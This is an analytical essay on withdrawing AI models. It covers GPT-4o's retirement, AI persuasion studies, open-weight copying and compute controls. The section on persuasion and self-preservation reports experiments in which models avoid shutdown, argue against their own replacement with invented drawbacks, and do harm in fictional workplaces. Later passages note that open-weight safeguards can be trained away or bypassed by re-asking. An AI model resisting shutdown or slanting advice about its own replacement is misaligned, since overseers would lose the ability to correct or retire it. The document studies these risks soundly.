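Users valued GPT-4o's warmth, but that warmth was also a large part of what worried its critics. This makes it hard to offer a substitute that keeps what users liked without the risks. A new painkiller can relieve pain without raising the risk of a heart attack, but a new chatbot that flatters people less may seem cold to them for that reason. OpenAI tried to solve this by letting users adjust the warmth of its newer models, which could satisfy them but could also bring back some of the original problem.

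### Patients who wanted their drugs back

Some arthritis patients wanted Vioxx to return after Merck withdrew it. In February 2005 an FDA advisory panel voted 17 to 15 that the drug could go back on the market, but Merck never sold it again. Patients had more success with Lotronex, a drug for irritable bowel syndrome. Its maker withdrew it in November 2000 after reports of serious bowel complications and deaths. Patients campaigned for its return, and in June 2002 the FDA allowed it back under tight restrictions.

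These patients had a reasonable case. A drug can be too dangerous for most people and still be the best choice for someone who has tried everything else, and the same could be true of a chatbot. The FDA could limit Lotronex prescriptions to severe cases and have doctors monitor their patients. OpenAI similarly restricted its product by moving sensitive conversations to other models, but it decided when to do so from the text of a conversation, without a doctor who knew the person.

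People have mourned AI companions before. In 2023 the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play, and Lai cites research in which users compared the change to their companion's death. When another app, Soulmate, shut down, some users tried to recreate their companions on other services. Few of the GPT-4o protesters described moving elsewhere, and Lai thinks this is because many believed their companion could exist only in that model. Some did try, by building their own versions, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (2026).

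Unlike a painkiller, a chatbot can discuss its own withdrawal. Vioxx patients who read about the heart attacks could ask a doctor with no stake in the drug, whereas GPT-4o users who read that the model encouraged dependency could ask GPT-4o itself, even though its judgement was in doubt. If the model tended towards agreement, it might well have reassured them. A chatbot also adapts to each user over months of conversation, so part of what a user loses when it is withdrawn is unique to them.

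### Six months' delay

The protest kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for 190 days after the first removal. It worked because OpenAI was free to reverse its own decision. The complaints came from paying customers, some of whom were cancelling, and the company could restore the model in a few days at little cost. If a regulator had ordered the removal, the protesters would have needed to persuade officials or a court. They might have succeeded, as the Lotronex patients did, but that campaign took about a year and a half, and the patients went without the drug in the meantime.

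User loyalty delayed the withdrawal of this single model by 190 days but did not prevent it. The delay gave most people time to move to other models, and OpenAI went ahead with the second removal even though it drew a louder protest than the first. If GPT-4o had been seriously dangerous, the delay would have been harmful.

OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* states that GPT-4o, though retired from ChatGPT, remains available through the API, which lets developers build the company's models into their own software. On 17 February OpenAI removed the API version that had followed ChatGPT's updates, and the newest remaining fixed version dates from November 2024. Someone who rebuilt a companion with it would be talking to an older GPT-4o than the one they had lost. OpenAI could switch off that version too, because it had never released the weights that others would need to run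 the model themselves.

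## A product that can argue: experiments on AI persuasion and self-preservation

GPT-4o's defenders were its users, whatever help the model gave them with their appeals. A model could also put its own case to the officials deciding whether to remove it, so it may fail the condition that the product is passive. How badly it fails depends on three claims that need different evidence:

- AI can change people's minds in conversation. Large experiments support this.
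- Some models argue or act against being shut down. They do so in tests, but researchers disagree about why.
- A deployed model has influenced a decision about its own withdrawal. There is no evidence of this in the experiments, or in what Anthropic has published about retiring its models.

### How persuasive AI is

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), also published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 adults in the UK discuss politics with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for one side. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with the model for about nine minutes. In the average set-up, they ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's side than a control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions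 would increase this effect to 15.9 points.

That study had no human persuaders to compare with the models. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) added them in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. Nobody told the participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The strongest human persuaders were 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. They chose the ten policy questions that all the persuaders argued about, had about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

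| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement, compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

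(The lead over the coached debaters comes from a slightly different calculation, which would put the lead over the same class before coaching at 6.0 points.)

The coached debaters did not improve significantly, even though they had practised against the AI and seen what it would have written in their place. The AI stopped outperforming them only when the researchers made it write messages as short as theirs and at the same speed. Without these limits, it wrote nearly 300 words at a time and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 under the limits.

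In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity.

Greater persuasiveness often came with lower accuracy. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81 percent of the models' claims as accurate overall. When they told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, it became more persuasive, but 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. It seems likely that a model trying to produce a great many facts runs out of true ones. The falsehoods themselves did not seem to persuade people, because telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.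 In the 2026 experiments, accuracy varied widely between models, but participants could barely tell. The share of a conversation that was inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up.

The effects faded over the following months. A month after the first experiment of 2025, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the later participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect, and they detected no effect on a new decision about donating.

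It is unclear how far these results apply to a regulator. The participants were paid volunteers with little at stake, and none of them was deciding whether to shut down an AI system. An official would have more than fifteen minutes to decide, and could consult colleagues and rival experts. But an official who uses a chatbot for work receives text much like what the participants saw, which was long, factual, quickly produced and hard to check. The official may also talk to the chatbot every day, and researchers do not yet know whether its persuasive effect accumulates over repeated conversations.

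### What models do when asked to stop

The models in those experiments argued for whatever position the researchers gave them. A separate question is whether a model would argue or act on its own behalf, and two 2025 studies of this drew most of the attention.

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave models maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that in a later version of the study, which covered thirteen models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. When the researchers added an instruction to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 percent when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else.

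Anthropic's study of "agentic misalignment" put models in fictional workplaces and gave some of them information that they were about to be replaced. According to the company's account, which *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces as survey material, models from every major provider it tested were at least sometimes willing to do serious harm when they had enough autonomy and faced an obstacle to their goals. Anthropic also said that it knew of no real case of this behavior.

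Critics think the tests themselves produced much of this behaviour. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in Palisade's set-up. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, the team concluded that the model was trying to finish what it took to be its main task. The resistance disappeared once the instructions clearly gave shutdown priority. According to Thorstad, it also disappeared when the team told three models that they would be wiped and replaced with a more capable system, although a model trying to survive should have resisted more. Thorstad adds that Palisade tested only one task, that no serious harm would have followed if a model had kept running, and that most of the resistance came from Grok 4.

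Ambiguous instructions are a good reply to the claim that models want to live, but they may not settle the matter. A commenter on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* suggested that a model may recognise that staying on helps with its task, yet not consider that reason enough to override a clear order. If so, better instructions outweigh the tendency without removing it, and the balance could change as developers train models on longer tasks. Anthropic's scenarios can be criticised on similar grounds because they gave the models few acceptable ways to object. A contrived test can show that a behaviour is possible, but it is very weak evidence of how common the behaviour would be in ordinary use.

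In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested models in conditions closer to ordinary use. They inserted stop requests into recordings of 150 programming tasks and work sessions, 50 of them real sessions with human developers, and ran 63,000 tests on seven recent models. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request was genuine. They failed to comply in 0.8 percent of tests on one set of tasks, 3.6 percent on another and 1.4 percent in the developers' sessions. The highest failure rate was 11.7 percent, for the open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B. Claude Fable 5's rate never exceeded 0.1 percent.

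Without the signature check, Fable 5 ignored 23 percent of the requests to stop on one set of tasks, and Qwen ignored 47.5 percent. Some suspicion is reasonable, since a model that obeys every message telling it to stop is easy to sabotage. When the researchers hid fake requests in files, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32, while Fable 5 stopped for one.

Doubt about who sent the request can't explain all the failures. In the developers' sessions, about 60 percent of them came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. These made up fewer than 200 of 21,000 tests, and a few may have been clumsy mistakes. In nearly a fifth of all the failures in those sessions, the model replied that it would stop but chose the option to postpone. In about a quarter, it replied that the task came first.

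All of these tests depend on an agent stopping itself, but the provider of a hosted model can shut it down without its cooperation, as the shutdown of Fable 5 showed. Resistance of this kind could make it harder to halt a particular job safely. In withdrawing a hosted model, what the model tells the people making the decision matters more.

### Asking a model whether to replace it

In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) tested how models advise on their own replacement. They wrote 1,000 scenarios in which an organisation could replace its AI system with one that scored up to five percentage points better on average. Each model judged every scenario twice with the same scores, once as the system in use and once as the proposed replacement. The researchers counted how often a model recommended keeping the old system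 when it was in that role, and switching when it was in the role of the new one.

Thirteen of the 23 models did this in more than 40 percent of scenarios. The rate was 77.7 percent for a version of Grok 4, 61.3 percent for GPT-5.2 and 3.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the role of the system in use, the biased models often invented drawbacks of switching, such as operational risk, but they dismissed the same drawbacks in the role of the replacement. The bias was strongest when the new system was only slightly better, and it persisted in scenarios that described keeping the old system as a security risk.

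The researchers take zero as the score of a rational adviser, but a model that flipped a coin each time would score 25 percent, so the lower scores are hard to interpret. Such a model would also vote against itself in both roles just as often, which the researchers say was extremely rare. A better objection is that the models were playing a part. A model told that it is the candidate for a job may argue like a candidate, and a candidate has no existing position to preserve. But an official who asks a chatbot whether to replace it also puts it in a role, perhaps without noticing, and the advice would be slanted whatever the cause.

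Developers can increase or reduce this tendency. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models that researchers trained to argue against their replacement by citing concrete losses, such as unfinished work and knowledge of their users. In one test conversation, a separate AI judge gave the model 8 out of 10 for self-preservation, meaning that it argued clearly for itself but did not refuse or deceive. Such losses can be real, as the Pentagon's developers found when they had to rebuild their workflows. An official would be wrong to ignore the argument just because the model made it.

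### Anthropic's retirement interviews

Anthropic has given its models a formal way to comment on their own retirement. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), it promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model it retires and record the model's preferences, especially about future models, but did not promise to act on them. In a pilot interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 gave broadly neutral responses about its retirement. Its responses included requests for a standard interview procedure and more help for users attached to a departing model, and Anthropic began work on both.

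Anthropic's most speculative reason is that models may have experiences or preferences that matter morally. If they do, retiring them could wrong them, and an interview is an easy precaution. The company also gives a safety reason. In fictional tests, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence. It preferred ethical means but behaved badly when the scenario gave it no other option. A model with an accepted way to object may have less reason to look for other ways. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger thezvi praised the promises for going beyond anything he had seen from other AI companies.

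The worry is that an interview brings a product's own view into the process of withdrawing it, though that view seems to have had little influence so far. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes the first full retirement under the new rules, in January 2026. Opus 3 said it was at peace with its retirement and wanted somewhere to share its thoughts, so Anthropic gave it a newsletter. The company also kept the model available to paying subscribers, but attributed this to the model's unusual character and its popularity with users and researchers. The interview affected what Opus 3 did after retirement, and Opus 3 had not asked Anthropic to reverse the decision. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* noted that Anthropic had made no similar commitment for future models.

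It is also unclear what an interview measures. Anthropic accepts that the setting can bias a model's answers, and says that training models to regard retirement more positively is part of the solution to shutdown avoidance. A model trained this way may then report that it doesn't mind being retired. *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Starlight, 2026), an essay for the research group Anima Labs, finds newer Claude models much less averse to retirement than older ones. Starlight suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with Anthropic in ways that damage them. Training could produce the same answers without damaging the models, and the interviews alone cannot show which explanation is right.

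An interview like this would move a regulator considering a dangerous model but reveal almost nothing about the danger, so it would be sensible to hold it after the decision. Anthropic's procedure already works roughly this way, because it interviews models it has chosen to retire. The promise to keep the weights may be more useful here, since officials can act sooner if they can reverse a mistaken withdrawal. But someone would have to guard the stored weights of a dangerous model.

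### How a small shift reverses a decision

A model would not need to be very persuasive to change the result of a close decision. Suppose that officials see a 12 percent chance that a model is dangerous (p), that it would do $1 billion of damage a year if it is (H), and that removing it would cost $100 million a year (C). The expected harm, p × H, is $120 million, which exceeds C, so they should withdraw it. The table shows what happens if they then ask the model to help them review the evidence. (All of the numbers are invented.)

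| What the model persuades them of | p | p × H | C | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12% | $120 million | $100 million | Withdraw |
| The evidence of danger is weaker than it looked | 9% | $90 million | $100 million | Keep |
| Replacing the model would cost more than they thought | 12% | $120 million | $130 million | Keep |
| A little of both | 11% | $110 million | $115 million | Keep |

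A shift of three percentage points in p is enough to reverse the decision, and in the last row one point is enough because the estimated cost has also risen. We cannot tell from the persuasion experiments whether a model could achieve this, because they measured agreement with political statements, and 13 points on that scale are not equivalent to 13 percentage points of probability. If the officials had started with p at 40 percent, the model would have had to persuade them to lower it by more than 30 points.

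The bias that Migliarini and colleagues found was also strongest in close decisions, and the switching costs that their models invented would raise C. Persuasion fades over several months, but this offers limited comfort because an official might sign the decision the next morning and never return to it.

The model could also be right. If the true probability of danger were 5 percent, an argument that lowered the officials' estimate from 12 percent to 9 percent would make that estimate more accurate. But the officials might be no better than the participants in the persuasion experiments at telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

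### Companies argued for their products too

Companies have long defended their products. Merck's argument about naproxen helped keep Vioxx on sale for years, and asbestos companies won in court. One could see a model that argues for itself as another form of company advocacy, especially since the company decides how to train it.

Product safety regulators often depend on interested parties, sometimes even as advisers, so this problem is not new with AI. The FAA let Boeing employees do part of the certification of the 737 MAX on its behalf, and the agency's estimate of p was too low partly because Boeing had apparently not shared its simulator result.

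Still, a conversation with the product differs from a submission by its maker. Officials knew that the naproxen argument came from Merck and could discount it. If an official asks a model to summarise 400 incident reports about that same model, the summary looks like ordinary office work, and the official may not notice which reports it plays down. Opponents can often read and answer a company's submission in a public file, but a chat may leave no public record. If the official's colleagues, journalists covering the case and researchers checking the evidence also used the model, it could make the same mistake for all of them, and their agreement would look like independent confirmation.

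An AI model could already influence a decision about its own withdrawal. Pentagon staff reportedly used Claude to help write briefs for senior officials, and the department kept using the model while removing it. If one of those briefs had been about the removal, Claude would have been helping to advise officials on whether or how to remove it.

A model that can answer questions about itself therefore does not meet the passive-product condition. This could lead to worse decisions about withdrawal, though so far there is no evidence that a model has changed one. An agency could reduce the risk with an ordinary conflict-of-interest rule that bars anyone working on a withdrawal from using the model in question to gather or weigh the evidence. The rule should also cover other models from the same company, because Migliarini and colleagues found that models favoured their own product line in comparisons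 based on real test scores. A competitor's model would avoid that bias, but its maker would profit from the withdrawal. Agency staff could also read the incident reports themselves, provided the agency still employs enough people who can do this without AI.

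## Open-weight models: removing the original after copies exist

After an agency decides to withdraw a hosted model, the provider can remove it alone, despite any objections. The developer of an open-weight model can delete the copy it published, but it has no list of the people who downloaded the model and no access to their machines.

### WizardLM-2

In mid-April 2024 a team at Microsoft Research Asia published WizardLM-2, which Microsoft claimed was among the most powerful open models. The team had built one version by further training Mixtral 8x22B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI. Microsoft required its Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before publication, after testing whether it would produce, for example, violent or disturbing content, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers*. The team had skipped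 this step. Within hours of publication, Microsoft deleted the model from GitHub and from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In an apology quoted by Android Authority, the team wrote that it had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing and was completing the test quickly.

Several people who had already downloaded the weights uploaded them again to the same two websites. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* concluded the following week that the model "effectively can never be removed from the internet". OctoAI, a company that ran open models for its customers, had added WizardLM-2 to its service almost immediately and was still offering it after Microsoft withdrew it. OctoAI listed the model as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", so a search of the service for the original name might not have found it. The company also published its own version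 of the test that Microsoft's team had missed, in *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*.

Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 because of a missing test, and nobody had shown that the model was dangerous. It is also weak by 2026 standards, so it now matters little whether copies survive. But within a few hours of its release, people had made copies that Microsoft could not withdraw, whereas Anthropic could still withdraw Claude Fable 5 after three days.

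### Gemma and DeepSeek

Gemma is Google's family of open-weight models. In the autumn of 2025, people could download it, use it through Google's API or try it in AI Studio, a website for developers. Marsha Blackburn, a US senator from Tennessee, then complained that Gemma had made up a rape allegation against her. Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, saying that non-developers had been asking it factual questions there, which the company had "never intended", according to Dataconomy's *Google pulls Gemma AI after senator says it fabricated a rape story* (2025). Developers could still use it through the API, according to Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025).

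In a letter to Google's chief executive on 19 November, Blackburn (2025) objected that this had not contained the model. She wrote that developers had already built the same weights into hundreds of applications and that more than 200 million people had downloaded Gemma. That figure may count downloads rather than people, since developers and automated systems often download the same model many times. She told Google to shut its models down until it could control them. Google could have shut down Gemini, which it hosts, but not copies of Gemma on other people's computers.

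Removing Gemma from AI Studio was a sensible answer to the problem Google described, because members of the public were the most likely to take an invented allegation as fact. Blackburn was right that the removal did not affect the other applications. Google has continued to release open weights, and a table compiled by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists a new Gemma model from April 2026.

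Several governments restricted the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025, but most were worried about its app, which stores users' input on computers in China. On 30 January Italy's data protection authority, the Garante (2025), restricted the company's processing of Italians' data after DeepSeek told the regulator that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. South Korea suspended new downloads from mid-February until the end of April, according to Insurance Journal's *Governments, Regulators Increase Scrutiny of Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek* (2026). DW's *DeepSeek* (2025) reported that people who already had the app could keep using it. Australia and Taiwan banned the app from government use.

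None of this took DeepSeek's weights out of circulation. In July 2025 the Czech government banned DeepSeek's products from state-owned devices, and its cybersecurity agency, NÚKIB (2025), issued a wider warning. Both exempted DeepSeek's open models if people ran them locally with no connection to the company's servers. Microsoft similarly barred its employees from the app but offered the model to customers on its own cloud service, according to Entrepreneur's *Microsoft Employees Are Banned From Using This Popular AI App*.

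Exempting local copies from the DeepSeek bans made sense because the danger was that data would reach China, and a local copy sends nothing there. If the danger came from what the model could do, a ban would have to cover local copies too. These governments were not trying to remove the open weights, so the bans are weak evidence that governments cannot do so.

### A stock that people can copy

The difference between banning a chemical and withdrawing published weights is easier to see with a stock-and-flow model, which tracks how much of something exists (the stock) and what adds to it or takes away from it (the flows). For a chemical already in use,

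change in stock each year = production − d × stock

where d is the fraction that leaks, wears out or goes to disposal each year. A ban reduces production to zero, and the stock then shrinks by itself. If refrigerators and air conditioners hold 100,000 tonnes of a chemical and lose a tenth of it each year, about 35,000 tonnes remain after ten years and 12,000 after twenty.

Weights need another term, because anyone who holds a copy can make more:

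change in copies each month = official downloads + (c − r) × copies

Here c is the number of new copies that people make each month for every existing copy, and r is the fraction of existing copies that they delete or lose each month. When the developer withdraws the model, official downloads fall to zero, but c stays the same. The number of copies keeps growing as long as c is larger than r.

The table compares the refrigerant with a model that had 10,000 copies in circulation. It assumes that the authorities do extraordinarily well and destroy all the copies but one on the first day. After that, each copy gives rise to one more every month, and nobody deletes any. (All of these numbers are invented.)

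| Time since the ban | Refrigerant left | Copies of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Just before | 100,000 tonnes | 10,000 |
| One day | 100,000 tonnes | 1 |
| 6 months | 95,000 tonnes | 64 |
| 12 months | 90,000 tonnes | 4,096 |
| 14 months | 88,000 tonnes | 16,384 |

The ban on the refrigerant eventually works, though it looks useless at first. Fourteen months after the action against the model, there are more copies than before it, despite what first looked like an almost complete success.

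Copying a model takes little money or time, though it would slow down once everyone who wanted the model had it, and might stop if people lost interest. The weights of Kimi K3, a very large model that Moonshot AI published in July 2026, take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*. That fits on an ordinary external hard drive, and a one-gigabit internet connection could transfer it in about three and a half hours. Running a model of that size takes far more expensive hardware, but people who can't run it can still store a copy and pass it on to someone who can.

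The authorities are also very unlikely to get every copy. Suppose 1,000 people each have one, and each person has a 99 percent chance of deleting it or losing it to the police. On average ten copies survive, and the chance that none does is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. Even at 99.9 percent, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one copy survives.

### What asbestos and CFCs left behind

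Societies have withdrawn products before without being able to recover all the existing stock. Asbestos is still in millions of buildings, and CFCs have kept leaking from old refrigerators, air conditioners and insulating foam since the Montreal Protocol ended their production. People still regard the treaty as a great success. Few withdrawals in history have recovered every unit, so it is unfair to dismiss the withdrawal of an open-weight model merely because some copies would remain.

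Anyone with a remaining copy of a model's weights can make enough copies to supply the whole world again. Chemicals left behind after a withdrawal can do only limited harm, because they can't be used to make more. An old refrigerator can release only the CFCs inside it, and an asbestos ceiling contains a fixed amount of asbestos. Making more of either takes a factory or a mine, which inspectors can find.

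People can also change weights after downloading them. Developers can usefully adapt a model to a hospital's records or a local language, but each altered version is a different file, so a website that blocks exact matches of the original will miss it. In July 2026 a large group of technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter asking the US government not to restrict open models prematurely. The signatories conceded that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse".

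Some people modify a model to remove its safeguards. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, explains that a developer cannot monitor or ban users who run the model themselves, and that these users can leave out any separate filter. The developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but people with the weights can often undo that training easily. The institute's testers did not need to undo it when DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, because they could get past the refusal by asking again a few times. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report by the Centre for Future Generations, similarly warns that people can bypass a released model's safeguards by training it further.

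Because anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model, its developer also cannot correct existing copies remotely, as Waymo did with its cars. The developer can publish a safer version but cannot install it on anyone's machine, and the people it most wants to reach have the least reason to switch.

### Delisting and legal bans

If Hugging Face, GitHub and the large cloud companies delisted a model, people would have to find it through file-sharing networks or private contacts, and most would choose something else. In the mathematical model above, delisting lowers c. That could be enough when the harm comes from careless or casual use, as it did with Gemma's false allegation, but it is much less useful against a criminal group that needs only one copy and can keep it for years. Sites would also have to keep removing new copies, since people uploaded WizardLM-2 again to the same sites from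 which Microsoft had removed it.

A legal ban would go further, because companies generally obey the law even when nobody is checking. Start-ups seem to expect that they would comply, since they would have little reason to oppose a ban they planned to ignore. ComplexDiscovery reported that nearly 200 of them wrote to President Trump in July 2026 asking him not to ban American access to Chinese open-weight models. They warned that a ban would raise costs for small companies and entrench a few dominant American providers.

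The people most likely to obey a ban on a model are also the least likely to do harm with it. Suppose that 10,000 organisations use a model and 20 of them use it for cyberattacks. If 95 percent of the honest users comply and none of the attackers do, the ban removes nearly all of the model's benefits and none of the attacks. A ban is more useful when the danger comes from honest use, for example if a model gives subtly wrong medical advice, because the people who obey would otherwise have done the damage.

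### How far open models trail closed ones

Another reply is that surviving copies matter less as newer models overtake them. Epoch AI measured how quickly this happens, using an index that combines many tests of ability. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date when the world's leading model was not significantly better. The average gap was four months, or six if the open model's estimated score must be higher than that of the closed model it is catching. The gap in index scores was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

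These figures probably make open models look closer to closed ones than they are. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to public tests, and that closed companies sometimes hold back their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost half, so a measured gap of four months would really be about eight. But private testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may degrade the models' performance and make the gap look larger.

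UK AISI reported in July 2026 that the best open models were four to seven months behind closed models at hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. It got as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025 on a simulated attack on a company's network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulated network had no staff defending it, so success there does not mean the model could break into a well-protected company.

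The gap in hacking ability between open and closed models may not keep narrowing. UK AISI cautioned that its results could not show whether open models would match the large jump that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 and found it significantly below the latest leading models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the hacking gap at six to seven months, with the newer GLM-5.3 as the leading open model.

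If open-weight models stay about half a year behind hosted ones, then some months after a government switches off a hosted model because of a dangerous ability, an open model with a similar ability will be available. In Anthropic's test of the Fable 5 jailbreak, the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could already find the same software flaws. The government would gain time to prepare, which may be worth a lot, but to withdraw the whole class of models for good, it would have to stop the open release as well.

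### Why an overtaken model can still do damage

Newer models lower an old model's relative capability but not its absolute capability, meaning the tasks it can do. Suppose the best model can exploit 100 software flaws, and two years later the best models can exploit 1,000. The old model can still exploit the same 100 flaws on any computer whose owner has not fixed them. If owners have fixed 90 of them everywhere, those repairs, rather than the newer models, have made the old model much less dangerous.

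Newer models can help with those repairs, so a model that has been overtaken often does become less dangerous in computer security. But repairs take time to reach users. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 used public security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. An attacker therefore needs only a model that can build an attack before the update arrives, even if better models exist.

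Other dangers depend even less on how a model ranks against newer ones. If a model could guide someone through making a pathogen, a better model released the next year would not make the instructions less accurate. A vaccine might reduce the danger, but developing and distributing one takes much longer than updating software. Abilities also become cheaper to use. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched the performance of the leading models within a year.

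### What open release protects

People who defend open weights often value the same property that makes withdrawal impossible. UK AISI, which is worried about misuse, lists "a dependable base that providers can’t change or deprecate" among the benefits of open weights. Someone who had built a companion on an open-weight model in 2025 would not have had to plead with a company to bring it back, as GPT-4o's users did. European organisations that lost Mythos 5 in June 2026 because of a US government order could have kept running a model whose weights they held.

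The protection also works against the Chinese government. Chinese companies train their models to comply with the country's censorship rules, but people abroad who have the weights can often undo much of that training, according to OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs*. The same methods can remove safeguards against misuse.

The companies that signed the July letter also argued that open weights let customers keep their data private and avoid depending on one supplier, and that competition lowers prices. They said that a few closed models would be "single points of failure", and that defenders need AI as capable as their attackers'. For example, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems earlier that month, leading American closed models blocked the company's requests to process the evidence because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker.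 Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help contain the attack.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, thinks systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who replies that hospitals can't match a ransomware gang's ability to change tactics in a week. The Hugging Face case only partly supports Delangue, because the company has unusually skilled staff who could set up a model during an attack. It might also have avoided its problem if the closed providers had offered verified defenders a version with fewer refusals, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5.

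Anthropic did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company had never called for a ban on open weights, and that models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He rejected the claim that openness reliably favours defenders and proposed safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Both sides have money at stake, as Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells chips used to run open ones.

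Much of the dispute is about what Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford and Princeton call marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond what people could already do with closed models or a web search. This is the right measure for a single release, but if each new model is only slightly more capable than the last, each can add little risk while the total grows a great deal. After the first few releases, developers can truthfully say that withdrawing any one model would achieve little.

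A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up the ability to withdraw it, which can greatly increase the expected damage. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a new model has a 5 percent chance of having a dangerous ability that would cause $1 billion of damage a year, and that people would notice after three months. If the model were hosted, its provider would then withdraw it, after $250 million of damage. If the weights were open, the damage might continue for four years, until defences caught up, and reach $4 billion. Given the 5 percent chance, the expected damage is $12.5 million for the hosted model and $200 million for the open one, so open release is worthwhile only if it brings at least $187.5 million more in benefits. For most models the chance of serious danger is probably much lower than 5 percent, and then open release can easily be the better choice.

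Developers should weigh this before they publish the weights. In related guidance, UK AISI considers it especially important at that stage to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has less dangerous knowledge to reveal, and to have testers audit the model with full access. A developer can also offer the model as a hosted service first, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, 11 days before it published the weights. The British and American institutes tested the model in that period, when Moonshot could still have withdrawn it. A few months would give testers a much better chance of finding a serious danger, though people who wanted to run the model themselves would have to wait.

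## Computing power as a physical chokepoint: chips, data centres and emergency stops

A model's weights do nothing until someone loads them onto a computer that can run them. Hoque's argument that AI has no chokepoint rests mainly on how easily people can copy weights, but they can't copy chips. A government might therefore be able to control the machines even if it could never find every file.

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* is more sceptical, warning that "there's no single plug to pull" because the strongest AI systems run across many computers. Which view is right depends on the model's size and on whether the aim is to stop people from training it, offering it to millions of users or running a single copy.

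### Few owners, very large sites

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) makes the best-known case that governments can control AI through its hardware. Developers need data, algorithms and computing power. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hide, but officials can detect large computing sites, count the chips in them and deny people access to those chips. Very few companies can make the chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the leading AI chips, and it relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

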